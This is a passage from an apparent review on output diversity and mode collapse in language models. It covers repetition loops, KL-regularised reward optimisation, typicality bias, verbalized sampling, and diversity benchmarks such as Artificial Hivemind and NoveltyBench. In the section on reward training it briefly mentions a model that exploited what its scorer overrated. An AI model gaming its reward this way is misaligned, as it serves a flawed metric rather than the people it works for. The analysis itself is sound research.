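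Data cannot be the whole explanation, though. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared families of small models trained on the same corpus. Pythia models often reached a line break and then produced line breaks forever. Most GPT-Neo models also tended to reach a line break, but they then produced other tokens. The test showed each model only two tokens at a time, so it is weak evidence about conversations.

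Loops often begin before any sentence repeats word for word. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) sorted the sentences in a model's reasoning into 200 groups according to the model's internal activity. Before a verbatim loop, the reasoning was already cycling through the same few groups in different words. Once the exact repetition began, the entropy of the next token dropped towards zero, which is the fall in hₜ at the token level. On 700 problems designed to provoke loops, the rate of looping ranged from 62 percent for one small open model to about 5 percent for Claude Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1 did not loop at all on a sample of ordinary competition problems, so verbatim loops were already uncommon in the strongest models of 2025.

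### Two-step cycles

A model can also repeat itself without seeing its earlier repetitions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. The models saw only the latest version in each round. The texts soon began to alternate, each resembling the version from two rounds earlier.

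Wang and colleagues measured this as 1 minus the average edit distance between versions two steps apart, so 1 means perfect alternation. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. Induction heads cannot have copied the older version from the context, because it was no longer there. A more likely reason is that paraphrasing is reversible. If the model tends to produce two phrasings of the same thing, the instruction to change the wording moves it from one to the other, and the next instruction moves it back. When the context also included the previous version and the model had to avoid both, the cycle lengthened to three steps.

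The two-step cycle persisted when Wang and colleagues varied the prompt, raised the temperature or alternated between four different models. If the cycle depended on one model's character, switching models should have broken it. But their procedure encouraged narrowing, because at each round they generated ten candidates and kept the most probable. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle. Repeated content can therefore come from the task and the sampling method, regardless of the model's persona.

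### Tests that separate the two

The simplest test is to supply a new topic. If the conversation picks up again, it had run out of content. This doesn't show how many personas the model has, because model A would discuss the new topic as the same cheerful tutor. If the conversation develops the new topic for a while and then returns to its old subject, the model tends toward that subject, and this tendency may or may not be part of a persona.

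Some evidence suggests that a fresh start weakens verbatim copying. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, filled prompts with up to thirty copies of a word. As the number of copies grew, the word became more and more likely to appear immediately after them, but its probability in a new sentence rose at first and then fell. For Qwen2.5-14B, the probability in a new sentence peaked at about 22 percent after three copies and was below 7 percent after thirty. All 13 models showed some decline of this kind, but lists of one word are very different from a conversation. If a new topic fails to revive a run, the old repetitions may still be influencing it, so the experimenter should try the topic in an empty conversation before concluding that the model has nothing to say about it.

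Restarting with different random seeds shows what recurs across runs. If each run loops on something different, the model has several modes, as in the diversity training that Kong and colleagues tried. If every run ends in the same place, the cause may be a single persona or the shared prompt, so the restarts should also cover several unrelated prompts. Three runs can show at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of persona entropy, so they cannot distinguish a model with three personas from one with three hundred. Judges should also read the turns before the loop, because a blank message contains almost no evidence of which persona wrote it.

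Assigning a model a different role shows whether its usual persona is only a default. If a model told to be a surly ship's cook changes its manner, values and claims about itself, and keeps them changed, it can express more than one persona, even if it always returns to the same one without instructions. If its conversations as the cook dry up after twenty turns, just as they do in its usual persona, a lack of material explains this better than the persona does.

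Ko and Geiping tried a mild version of this test in a control experiment where both copies were neutral discussants instead of debaters. Each model still ended in its own region, so the debating roles had not created the differences. They had also subtracted the average embedding for each of their 20 topics, which removes much of the effect of the subject. In the main debates, the average squared distance from a model's endpoints to those of the nearest other model was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread of the model's own endpoints. But embeddings still mix character with phrasing, and a neutral discussant differs little in character from a debater. The experiment makes a topic-based explanation less likely, but it doesn't establish that each region is a persona.

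Another test measures verbatim overlap and asks judges who is speaking. Pipis and colleagues counted an answer as a loop if the same 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. Judges could read excerpts on different subjects from separate runs and decide whether the same character wrote them. High overlap within each run, with different speakers across runs, would suggest exhausted content without persona collapse. Low overlap with the same speaker in every run would suggest persona collapse without exhausted content. Low overlap alone doesn't rule out exhaustion, because the circular reasoning and the paraphrase cycles both repeated the same content in different words. A stock phrase shared by two runs may also lead judges to think the same character wrote both.

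The tests are hardest to interpret when the persona's own habits cause the repetition. For example, if an assistant is always polite and answers every goodbye with another, two copies of it can keep exchanging farewells for the rest of a conversation. The same character appears in every run, so H(Z) is low, and each new turn adds almost nothing, so hₜ is also low. A new topic may revive the conversation, but the farewells can resume at the next opportunity to say goodbye.

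Changing the persona helps separate the two causes only if the new persona does not bring extra material. An interviewer with a list of fifty questions would keep the conversation going, but so would the polite assistant if it had the list. A fairer comparison is a gruff persona that has no more to talk about than the assistant does and dislikes long farewells. If that conversation also becomes repetitive, a shortage of content is probably enough to cause the repetition. If it keeps developing, the polite persona's habits were part of the cause. If it stops after one curt goodbye, the endless farewells came from the polite persona, but the conversation may still have run out of content.

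## Does post-training make a model settle on one persona?

Post-training could narrow a model's output through the mathematics of reward training, the preferences of the people who rate answers, or imitation of a narrow set of examples. Any of these could make a model's answers more alike without making its characters more alike. Even if post-training narrows both, it might not be the only cause, because the prompt, the sampling settings and the base model also affect variety.

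### What reward training aims for

A model that maximised its reward without restraint would drift towards whatever the scoring program overrates, as the model whose stories all ended in weddings apparently did. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the starting model's probability of answer y, p(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

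Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / p₀(y))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β sets how strongly that difference is penalized.

The problem has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. At the optimum, no small shift of probability from one answer to another can improve the total, so r(y) − β ln(p(y) / p₀(y)) must have the same value for every answer. Solving for p(y) gives

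p*(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(r(y) / β)

Each answer's new probability is its starting probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one.

A hypothetical base model has four equally likely personas, whose answers earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The table shows how often each persona would answer at the optimum.

| Reward | Start | β = 0.5 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
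|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 25% | 32.9% | 86.5% | 99.995% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 27.0% | 11.7% | 0.005% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 22.1% | 1.6% | almost 0 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 18.1% | 0.2% | almost 0 |
| Entropy | 2 bits | 1.96 bits | 0.66 bits | under 0.001 bits |

At β = 0.05, the favourite persona speaks in 86.5 percent of conversations, although its reward is only 0.1 higher than the runner-up's. Each 0.1 difference in reward multiplies the odds of one persona over another by exp(0.1 / 0.05) = e², or about 7.4, so a difference of 0.3 multiplies them by about 400. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that with β as low as 0.001, the optimum is effectively a single solution. On their account, even an algorithm that solved the problem perfectly would collapse, so the training algorithm is not at fault.

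### What the penalty preserves

For any two answers a and b, the formula gives

p*(a) / p*(b) = p₀(a) / p₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the ratio stays as it was for any β. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves the same result for a simple training algorithm that has converged. If a base model speaks as a curt clerk 90 percent of the time and as a chatty teacher 10 percent of the time, and both receive the same reward, the trained model will keep the 90–10 split. The penalty doesn't add variety, so for the teacher to speak as often as the clerk, its answers would have to receive β ln 9 more reward, which is about 0.11 at β = 0.05. GX-Chen and colleagues base their remedy on this calculation, raising the reward of good but unlikely answers until all good answers are equally probable at the optimum. They report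 more diversity without a loss of quality.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives every option some probability if the starting model does. That is correct about the optimum, but the persona at 0.2 percent would appear in only about two of every thousand conversations, so the model has collapsed by the definition used here.

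Researchers also disagree about which part of the objective causes the collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes it to the direction in which training measures the divergence between the model and its target. The usual direction, reverse KL, penalises a model for writing things the target rarely produces, but does little to stop it ignoring some of the target's modes. Forward KL penalises those omissions instead. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the target itself is usually narrow, and that a forward-KL penalty tends to specify a narrow target as well. In the four-persona example, their point holds for either direction, since even an exact copy of the target would speak as the favourite 86.5 percent of the time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the collapse to maximising average reward itself, in which case weak penalties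 and poor exploration would not fully explain it.

Experiments support the general trade-off. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), diversity kept falling during training without the penalty, while the penalty preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried six values of β on a small Qwen model and compared them with a rival method, which rehearses correct solutions the model has already found. On a task called PantryPlan, the starting model was diverse, scoring 0.91 on the paper's measure. The strongest penalty kept diversity at 0.93, against 0.56 for the rival, and the model solved slightly more problems. But holding a model close to a weak starting point also preserves its weaknesses. On a mathematics task, the same penalty left more diversity than the rival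 (0.10 against 0.04), but the model solved only 21 percent of problems within eight attempts, against 82 percent for the rival.

### From rewarded answers to favoured personas

The four-persona example takes a shortcut, because rewards go to answers and not to characters. If each answer reveals which persona z wrote it, adding up the optimum over all of that persona's answers gives

P*(z) ∝ P₀(z) × average of exp(r / β) over the answers of z

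This average depends heavily on a persona's best answers. Suppose a reliable persona always earns a reward of 0.9, while an erratic one earns 1.0 half the time and 0.7 the other half, for a mean of 0.85. If they start out equally likely and β is 0.05, the erratic persona ends up with 79 percent of the conversations despite its lower mean, and it almost stops giving its poor answers. Reward training can therefore change both how often each persona appears and how it behaves.

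The formula also applies to each prompt separately, so the optimum could favour a poet when the user wants verse and a mechanic when the user's car won't start. One persona wins everywhere only if the reward favours the same manner on nearly every prompt. A scoring program that gives higher scores to a warm, organised tone might do that, whereas one that only checks whether a sum is right probably wouldn't. The formula explains why small preferences in the reward have large effects, but it doesn't show whether those preferences agree across prompts.

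### A taste for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the narrowing starts in the ratings, before any algorithm is involved. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. A rater choosing between two equally good jokes may therefore pick the more conventional one. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias, and model it by adding a term to the reward:

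r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln p₀(y)

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, p₀ is its probability under a base model, which stands in for familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias. Their version also has a noise term, but it is the same for all answers to a prompt and cancels out. Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y) / β)

Without the bias, equally good answers would keep their original proportions, but the bias shifts probability toward the ones that were already more likely. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and two equally good jokes that started at 75 and 25 percent end at 90 and 10 percent. The effect resembles lowering the temperature, except that it acts on whole answers rather than on tokens.

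To look for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and helpfulness. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The fitted α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

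The formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, but *Verbalized Sampling* fitted α using the average per token, so these values of α have to be divided by the answer's length before they go into the formula. For an answer of T tokens, the exponent is then 1 + α/(βT). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.05, it is 1.57 for a joke of 20 tokens but only 1.04 for an answer of 300 tokens. By this calculation, the measured bias sharpens the distribution noticeably for short answers but hardly at all for long ones, unless β is much smaller.

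It is also unclear how much of the effect is a bias. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organised, and a base model may assign a higher probability to clear writing. In a second test, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52 to 62 percent of pairs, across four datasets. One dataset contained ratings by GPT-4 and showed the pattern about as strongly as the others, so human psychology can't be the direct cause in every case. Zhang and colleagues leave the correction of biased reward models to future work. That would test the theory more directly, because if the theory is right, a model trained on corrected ratings should lose less variety.

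Typicality bias also cannot explain every mode. It raises all probabilities to the same power, which never changes their order, yet text-davinci-002's most likely numbers were not those of its base model. Something similar may apply to single words. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree". In only 14 categories was the most popular answer also the most common word in general use among the answers given. Word frequency is a crude measure of typicality, though, because a rare word might well be a likely answer to "Pick a word" under a base model.

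### Asking for five answers and their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues used this theory to develop a way around the collapse that needs no training. A chat model asked five times for a joke about coffee told the same one each time, about coffee filing a police report because it "got mugged". The new prompt adds one line: "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities." The model then wrote five different jokes, each with a probability. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, which is one particular joke when the prompt requests a single joke and a varied list when it requests a distribution.

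The researchers scored diversity from 0 to 100 percent, using the average distance between embeddings, and averaged the results over a range of models.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Asking for a list of answers with their probabilities raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Asking for a plain list produced 59 percent of that gain for stories, 66 percent for poems and 89 percent for jokes. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), human raters gave 1.83 to jokes requested one at a time, 2.93 to plain lists and 3.01 to lists with probabilities. The probabilities helped more when GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet had to name US states. With them, the distribution of answers was much closer to how often the states appear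 in a large collection of web text than it was with a plain list.

Other groups have found limits to this method. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that asking for probabilities did about as well as asking for all possible answers, or worse. When GPT-4o could list up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 93 percent of the possibilities if the prompt didn't ask for probabilities and 87 percent if it did. A small Llama model did slightly better when asked for them. Zhang and colleagues note that their method takes more computation and can lower the quality of weaker models' answers. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026), replacing some of a chat model's layers with those of its base model increased diversity even when the prompt already asked for probabilities. So the prompt does not recover all the variety missing from the trained model's distribution.

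The diversity score can also overstate what the list achieves. For each topic, the researchers collected 30 answers from six requests for five. If the model had returned the same five jokes every time, 360 of the 435 possible pairs would still have contained two different jokes. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can keep producing new answers across requests. It also doesn't show a range of personas, because one persona can tell five different jokes.

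### Imitation without a reward

Supervised fine-tuning on example answers involves no reward. The model learns to predict those answers just as it learned to predict web pages, and if the examples resemble each other, it accurately learns a narrow distribution. Most pipelines follow this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and then with reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as the result of a sum. To find out how much supervised fine-tuning matters, researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training.

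In the latest comparison, Parikh examined checkpoints from three open pipelines and found that supervised fine-tuning moved a model's answers towards those of the other models more than any other stage did. Later stages changed little. Because this measures agreement between models, it shows that fine-tuning leads separate models to favour the same answers.

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured variety within a single model by having a base model read ten answers to the same prompt in sequence. If the answers are alike, the earlier ones make the last one easy to predict. The score measures how unpredictable the last answer remains, and it is reduced when individual answers are incoherent. For the open model OLMo-2-7B, the score fell from 0.481 before post-training to 0.329 after fine-tuning, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 at the end of post-training.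 About three quarters of the drop came at the fine-tuning step. However, OLMo received the bare prompt before post-training and a chat-formatted prompt at the later checkpoints, so the change of format may explain part of the first drop.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, which found fine-tuning losses of 38 and 62 percent, gives the clearest evidence that the choice of examples matters. It followed two versions of Olmo 3 through the same three stages. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by just two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on examples from more sources. This second round of fine-tuning restored a median of 40 percent of the diversity that the first had removed, so the same training method can reduce diversity or increase it. The table gives the share of the base model's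 diversity that remained after each stage. The OLMo-2-7B row uses a different measure from the two Olmo 3 rows, so its percentages are not directly comparable with theirs.

| Model | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| OLMo-2-7B (Khoriaty and colleagues) | 68% | 59% | 58% |

DPO reduced diversity only a little in the Think model, which had little left by then, and much more in the Instruct model. Preference training can therefore contribute far more to the loss of diversity in one pipeline than in another, which helps explain why studies disagree about which stage causes it. In the *Verbalized Sampling* experiments with the Tulu 3 models, diversity under ordinary prompts fell from 22.5 percent in the base model to 5.3 percent after DPO. Asking for probabilities raised it to about 15 percent.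 Kirk and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that RLHF reduced diversity both among answers to one prompt and across prompts, but such early work mostly tested a training method without varying the training examples.

A third branch of Olmo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning or DPO. It kept 93 percent of the base model's diversity, even though its training had no KL penalty. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that diversity keeps falling without one, because the rewards covered narrow skills, while the diversity score averaged over 15 tasks, including stories and summaries that most of these rewards never touched. Models rewarded for code that ran correctly kept 88 percent, and those rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99 percent. Reward training therefore does not narrow everything a model writes, at least when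 the reward concerns only a few tasks. However, the models trained this way were much less reliable than Think. They solved 50 to 61 percent of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93 percent for Think.

Some of the lost diversity was only variety among wrong answers, which shrinks as a model makes fewer mistakes. On one set of programming problems, less than 10 percent of the drop in diversity remained when the researchers compared only correct answers. On a test of following instructions, 83 percent remained. Story writing has no wrong answers to remove, yet the number of effectively distinct stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. However, a judge model chose the trained models' stories over the base model's more than 97 percent of the time.

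### Narrower answers and narrower personas

Together, these comparisons are strong evidence that post-training usually narrows the range of a model's answers. They are much weaker evidence about personas, because their measures don't separate differences in speaker from differences in subject and phrasing. The Olmo 3 study warns that its measures cannot identify which perspectives a model has lost. A model could also keep the same average variety while losing a minority viewpoint entirely.

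One of its results does bear on personas. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, the Think model lost 78 percent of its variety in meaning. Yet its samples still contradicted each other more than they supported each other, according to a program that checks whether two statements agree. We wouldn't expect that from someone with settled values. The test can't distinguish whether the contradictions come from several viewpoints that share a style or from one inconsistent speaker. The Instruct model's samples contradicted each other less than the Think model's did, so its positions as well as its phrasing became more uniform. That is closer to a single persona, but the result covers only opinions on one kind of topic.

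The Assistant gives every reply in the post-training dialogues, so a model that imitates them well should speak as the Assistant by default, even if the dialogues cover a million subjects. Fine-tuning on broader examples could therefore make answers more varied while making the default persona more dominant. Lu and colleagues found that post-training ties a model only loosely to the Assistant, so a dominant default need not be hard to leave. Checking whether one persona dominates would require comparing the personas that speak at each checkpoint rather than the texts they produce.

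### Other sources of narrowing

Pre-training and the prompt also affect how narrow a model's answers are. The base model's probabilities p₀ appear in every version of the formula, so pre-training already determines which equally rewarded answers are most likely. On school mathematics problems, the Olmo 3 base model's correct answers amounted to only 1.7 effectively distinct ones, and post-training slightly reduced that to between 1.3 and 1.6. Parikh cites work by Fortier and colleagues, which similarly concludes that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies a convergence on shared favourites that the base model already has. The same Tulu 3 model gave answers almost three times as varied when prompted to give probabilities.

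In Parikh's census, lightly trained models and models that hobbyists had tuned to play characters gave less conventional answers than the big laboratories' assistants. Their answers averaged 2.50 bits of surprise, compared with 1.54 for models from the leading American laboratories. Each extra bit means that other models give the answer half as often. This fits the view that heavy post-training narrows output, but the models also differ in size, age and training data. The difference shrank when Parikh used greedy decoding. The unusual models sampled more widely, but their first choices were often the same as other models'.

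Safety training may also narrow a model to one persona, because it teaches stock refusals and cautious replies. But a model with its refusals trained away has usually still learned from thousands of example answers and from human preferences. If such a model remains narrow, safety training was not necessary for the narrowing, but the rest of post-training may still have caused it. A base model that has never seen an assistant dialogue is a better comparison for testing post-training as a whole, if both models get the same prompt format and sampling settings.

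## What can be learned by asking a chat model the same question many times?

Comparisons between base models and assistants depend on repeated sampling. An experimenter fixes the prompt and the sampling settings, asks the question in many separate conversations, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates the effective number of different answers. The conversations have to be separate because a model that can read its earlier answers may copy or avoid them.

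### Four ways to measure variety

Suppose ten requests to name a tree produce eight oaks, one maple and one birch. There are three different answers, but a user would nearly always get an oak. The effective number of answers takes this into account. If p is each answer's share of the total, it is

N = 1 / Σ p²

For the trees, N = 1 / (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.5. Ten oaks would give 1, and ten different trees would give 10. Some papers instead use the exponential of the entropy, which gives rare answers more weight and is about 1.9 here. Both are versions of the Hill number, which ecologists use to count species. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains that a Hill number of h means a system is as diverse as one with h equally common species.

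Counting distinct answers requires deciding which answers are the same, which is easy for names of trees and hard for stories. Mean pairwise embedding similarity avoids that decision. It is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of all pairs of answers (1,225 pairs for 50 answers).

The compression ratio measures repeated wording. It is the size of a file containing all the answers divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip, which replaces repeated strings with short references to an earlier copy. A file that shrinks from 10,000 bytes to 2,500 has a ratio of 4. A higher ratio means more repetition, but the measure doesn't detect ideas repeated in different words, and longer files tend to have higher ratios even when they are no more repetitive.

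The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), is an effective number that allows for partial similarity. For n answers, the experimenter writes all the pairwise similarities into an n × n matrix with ones on the diagonal, divides it by n and computes its eigenvalues λ. These add up to 1, so they have an entropy like any set of probabilities, and the score is

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

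For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2.

| Similarity | Eigenvalues | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

The Vendi Score can distinguish between sets of answers that have the same average similarity. Suppose ten answers form two groups of five, where answers in the same group are identical and answers in different groups have nothing in common. Their mean pairwise similarity is 0.44 and their Vendi Score is 2. If every pair had a similarity of 0.44 instead, the mean would be the same but the Vendi Score would be 6.

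None of these measures assesses the quality of the answers. As with Olmo 3's programming answers, incorrect reasoning accounted for much of the high diversity that *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) measured in base models. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (Le Bronnec and Yokota, 2026) counted the distinct useful results a model produced in a fixed number of attempts and found that simple measures of variation did not reliably predict this count.

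### The Artificial Hivemind study

For *Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known study of repeated sampling, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of real questions called Infinity-Chat. They started with 37,426 English queries from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and used GPT-4o to select the 26,070 that were open-ended, meaning they had many acceptable answers. About 58 percent of these asked for creative content and 15 percent for ideas, with some overlap.

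The researchers then gave 100 of these queries to more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. Each model answered each query 50 times at temperature 1, with a nucleus sampling threshold of 0.9. In 79 percent of cases, a model's 50 answers to a query had an average similarity above 0.8, whereas answers to unrelated queries had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. The researchers also tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which adjusts the cut-off for unlikely tokens to the model's confidence. Extreme repetition became rarer, but 61 percent of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

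Answers from different models were also similar, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both described a line of iPhone cases with the phrase "with bold, eye-catching", and two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth. The 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers to each query came from about eight different models on average. When the 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, a two-dimensional plot of the answers showed a large group in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver.

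The study also collected 31,250 human ratings, with 25 people scoring each of 750 answers and 25 comparing each of 500 pairs. Raters often disagreed about which answer was better. Reward models and judge models matched the average human score less well on answers that people considered about equally good, and on answers that people disagreed about. Some of the drop on similarly rated answers is unavoidable, because any correlation weakens when the scores vary little. Errors on these answers still matter, because reward training amplifies small differences in score.

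### How similar are answers with different ideas?

Two sensible answers to the same question share a topic, a vocabulary and usually a length, so an average similarity of 0.8 is less striking than it looks next to the 0.1 for unrelated queries. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore compared answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Using responses from 43 of the original models, they found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues reported 61 percent, which is two to three times as high, so there is some real repetition, but much less than the comparison with unrelated queries suggests. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes that comparison as a reference for the scale,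 not a matched baseline.

The same problem affects the Vendi Score when it uses these embeddings. If ten answers express ten different ideas and every pair has a similarity of 0.7, the score is only 3.2.

To check the metaphors without embeddings, Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90 percent of the original models' answers and a weaver in only 3 percent, so the second group was much less important than it appeared in the plot. Rivers also appeared in 80.5 percent of 750 answers from 15 newer models. Among the 617 of those answers that gave one metaphor rather than several, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86 (the exponential of the entropy). The models' answers to this question are therefore highly concentrated, although time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

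Embeddings can also exaggerate an increase in variety. When the prompt told the models they were a poet known for startling imagery, the effective number of directions in which the pooled embeddings varied rose from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

Neither study shows how people would answer the same questions. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might often choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of human answers but did not use them, because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

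### Distinct answers in current models

Other benchmarks count distinct answers directly. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so retelling a story with new names does not count. A classifier trained on 1,000 hand-labelled pairs makes this judgement, and it agreed with people on 79 percent of a test set (71 percent according to the paper's appendix). Out of ten answers, GPT-4o gave 2.9 distinct ones on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.7, but many were poor, and its combined score for variety and quality was lower than GPT-4o's.

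When Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro could see their previous answers and had to give a different one, their answers were roughly as varied as those of eight human writers. As with the list requests in the *Verbalized Sampling* experiments, the models could produce these alternatives but rarely did so in independent samples.

Parikh's census of one-word answers, updated in October 2026, has the newest scores. Each model answered each question eight times. The table gives the average number of distinct answers per question, the share of answers that differed from the most popular answer across all models, and the average surprise in bits. It includes Phi-4 and Hermes 4 70B as the two most unusual models.

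| Model | Distinct answers in eight | Not the most popular answer | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.0 | 73% | 5.30 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 5.7 | 61% | 3.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.5 | 43% | 1.98 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.4 | 36% | 1.81 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.6 | 35% | 1.41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.4 | 30% | 1.30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7 | 30% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.6 | 30% | 1.20 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.8 | 27% | 1.20 |

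Most leading models gave fewer than two distinct answers in eight tries. Across all 105 models, 95 percent of the trees named were oaks, and 46 percent of answers to "Pick a word" were "serendipity".

These scores depend on the conditions of the test. Of the 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. Requesting temperature 0 had no effect for 47 of the 105 models, including every Claude model, so experimenters do not always control the sampling. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that requiring answers in JSON, a structured data format, reduced variety in a repeat of an earlier version of the census.

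Eight tries can also miss a lot. An answer with a 10 percent chance of appearing on each try has a 43 percent chance of not appearing in any of the eight. Larger samples help, but with diminishing returns. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), models named people in various professions, and the number of different people soon levelled off as the samples grew.

A model can give varied words within one answer and still repeat itself across answers. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, asked models to list ten nouns as different from each other as possible. GPT-5.4 got the highest score, yet 39 of its 40 lists contained the word "quasar".

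Models may be growing more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* On a task asking for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average embedding distance between models from different companies fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the Infinity-Chat queries, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. Because each model answered each prompt once, these figures do not measure how often a model repeats itself. Parikh found no general trend after separating small models from flagships, though four of six major model families did become more conventional.

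### One character, one good answer or the same training data?

Low variety in the answers is consistent with a model having one persona, but it has at least two other possible explanations. The question may have an answer that almost anyone would choose, or models may have learned the same favourite answers from similar data.

Human answers help to test the first of these. In a survey of American students from around 2004, 31 percent named an oak first when asked for a tree. Across the 14 categories with complete human data, Parikh found an effective number of 8.9 answers among people and 2.2 among models, counting each model's favourite answer once. The comparison is rough because the students were asked for long lists and the models in the census were asked for single words. But the gap is too wide to be explained by some answers, such as oak, being obvious.

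Shared training data is harder to rule out. If models from more than twenty laboratories all choose the oak, that answer reveals almost nothing about which character is speaking, even if each model's character is very stable. Naming a country might reveal more about the speaker, and 66 percent of the students named their own. The models named the United States twice in 820 answers, and their other answers were spread across Japan, France, Canada and other countries. Country was one of only two categories, out of 20, in which the models' answers were less concentrated than the people's.

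Repeated answers can also be what a single character would give. *NoveltyBench* asked for the best car to buy in 2023. GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five sample answers, while the eight human writers each named a different car. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues point out that each of those people would probably have repeated their own choice if asked again. So a benchmark that compares one model with a group of people will give a low score to a model that behaves like one consistent person.

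A consistent persona could explain why a model repeats the same opinions, but not why its die rolls cluster. In another set of examples, GPT-4o rolled an imaginary 20-sided die five times, and every result was between 13 and 17. Someone with firm views on cars has no reason to favour those numbers. To learn about persona from repetition, an experimenter therefore needs questions that one character would answer consistently and different characters would answer differently.

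### Recognising which model wrote a text

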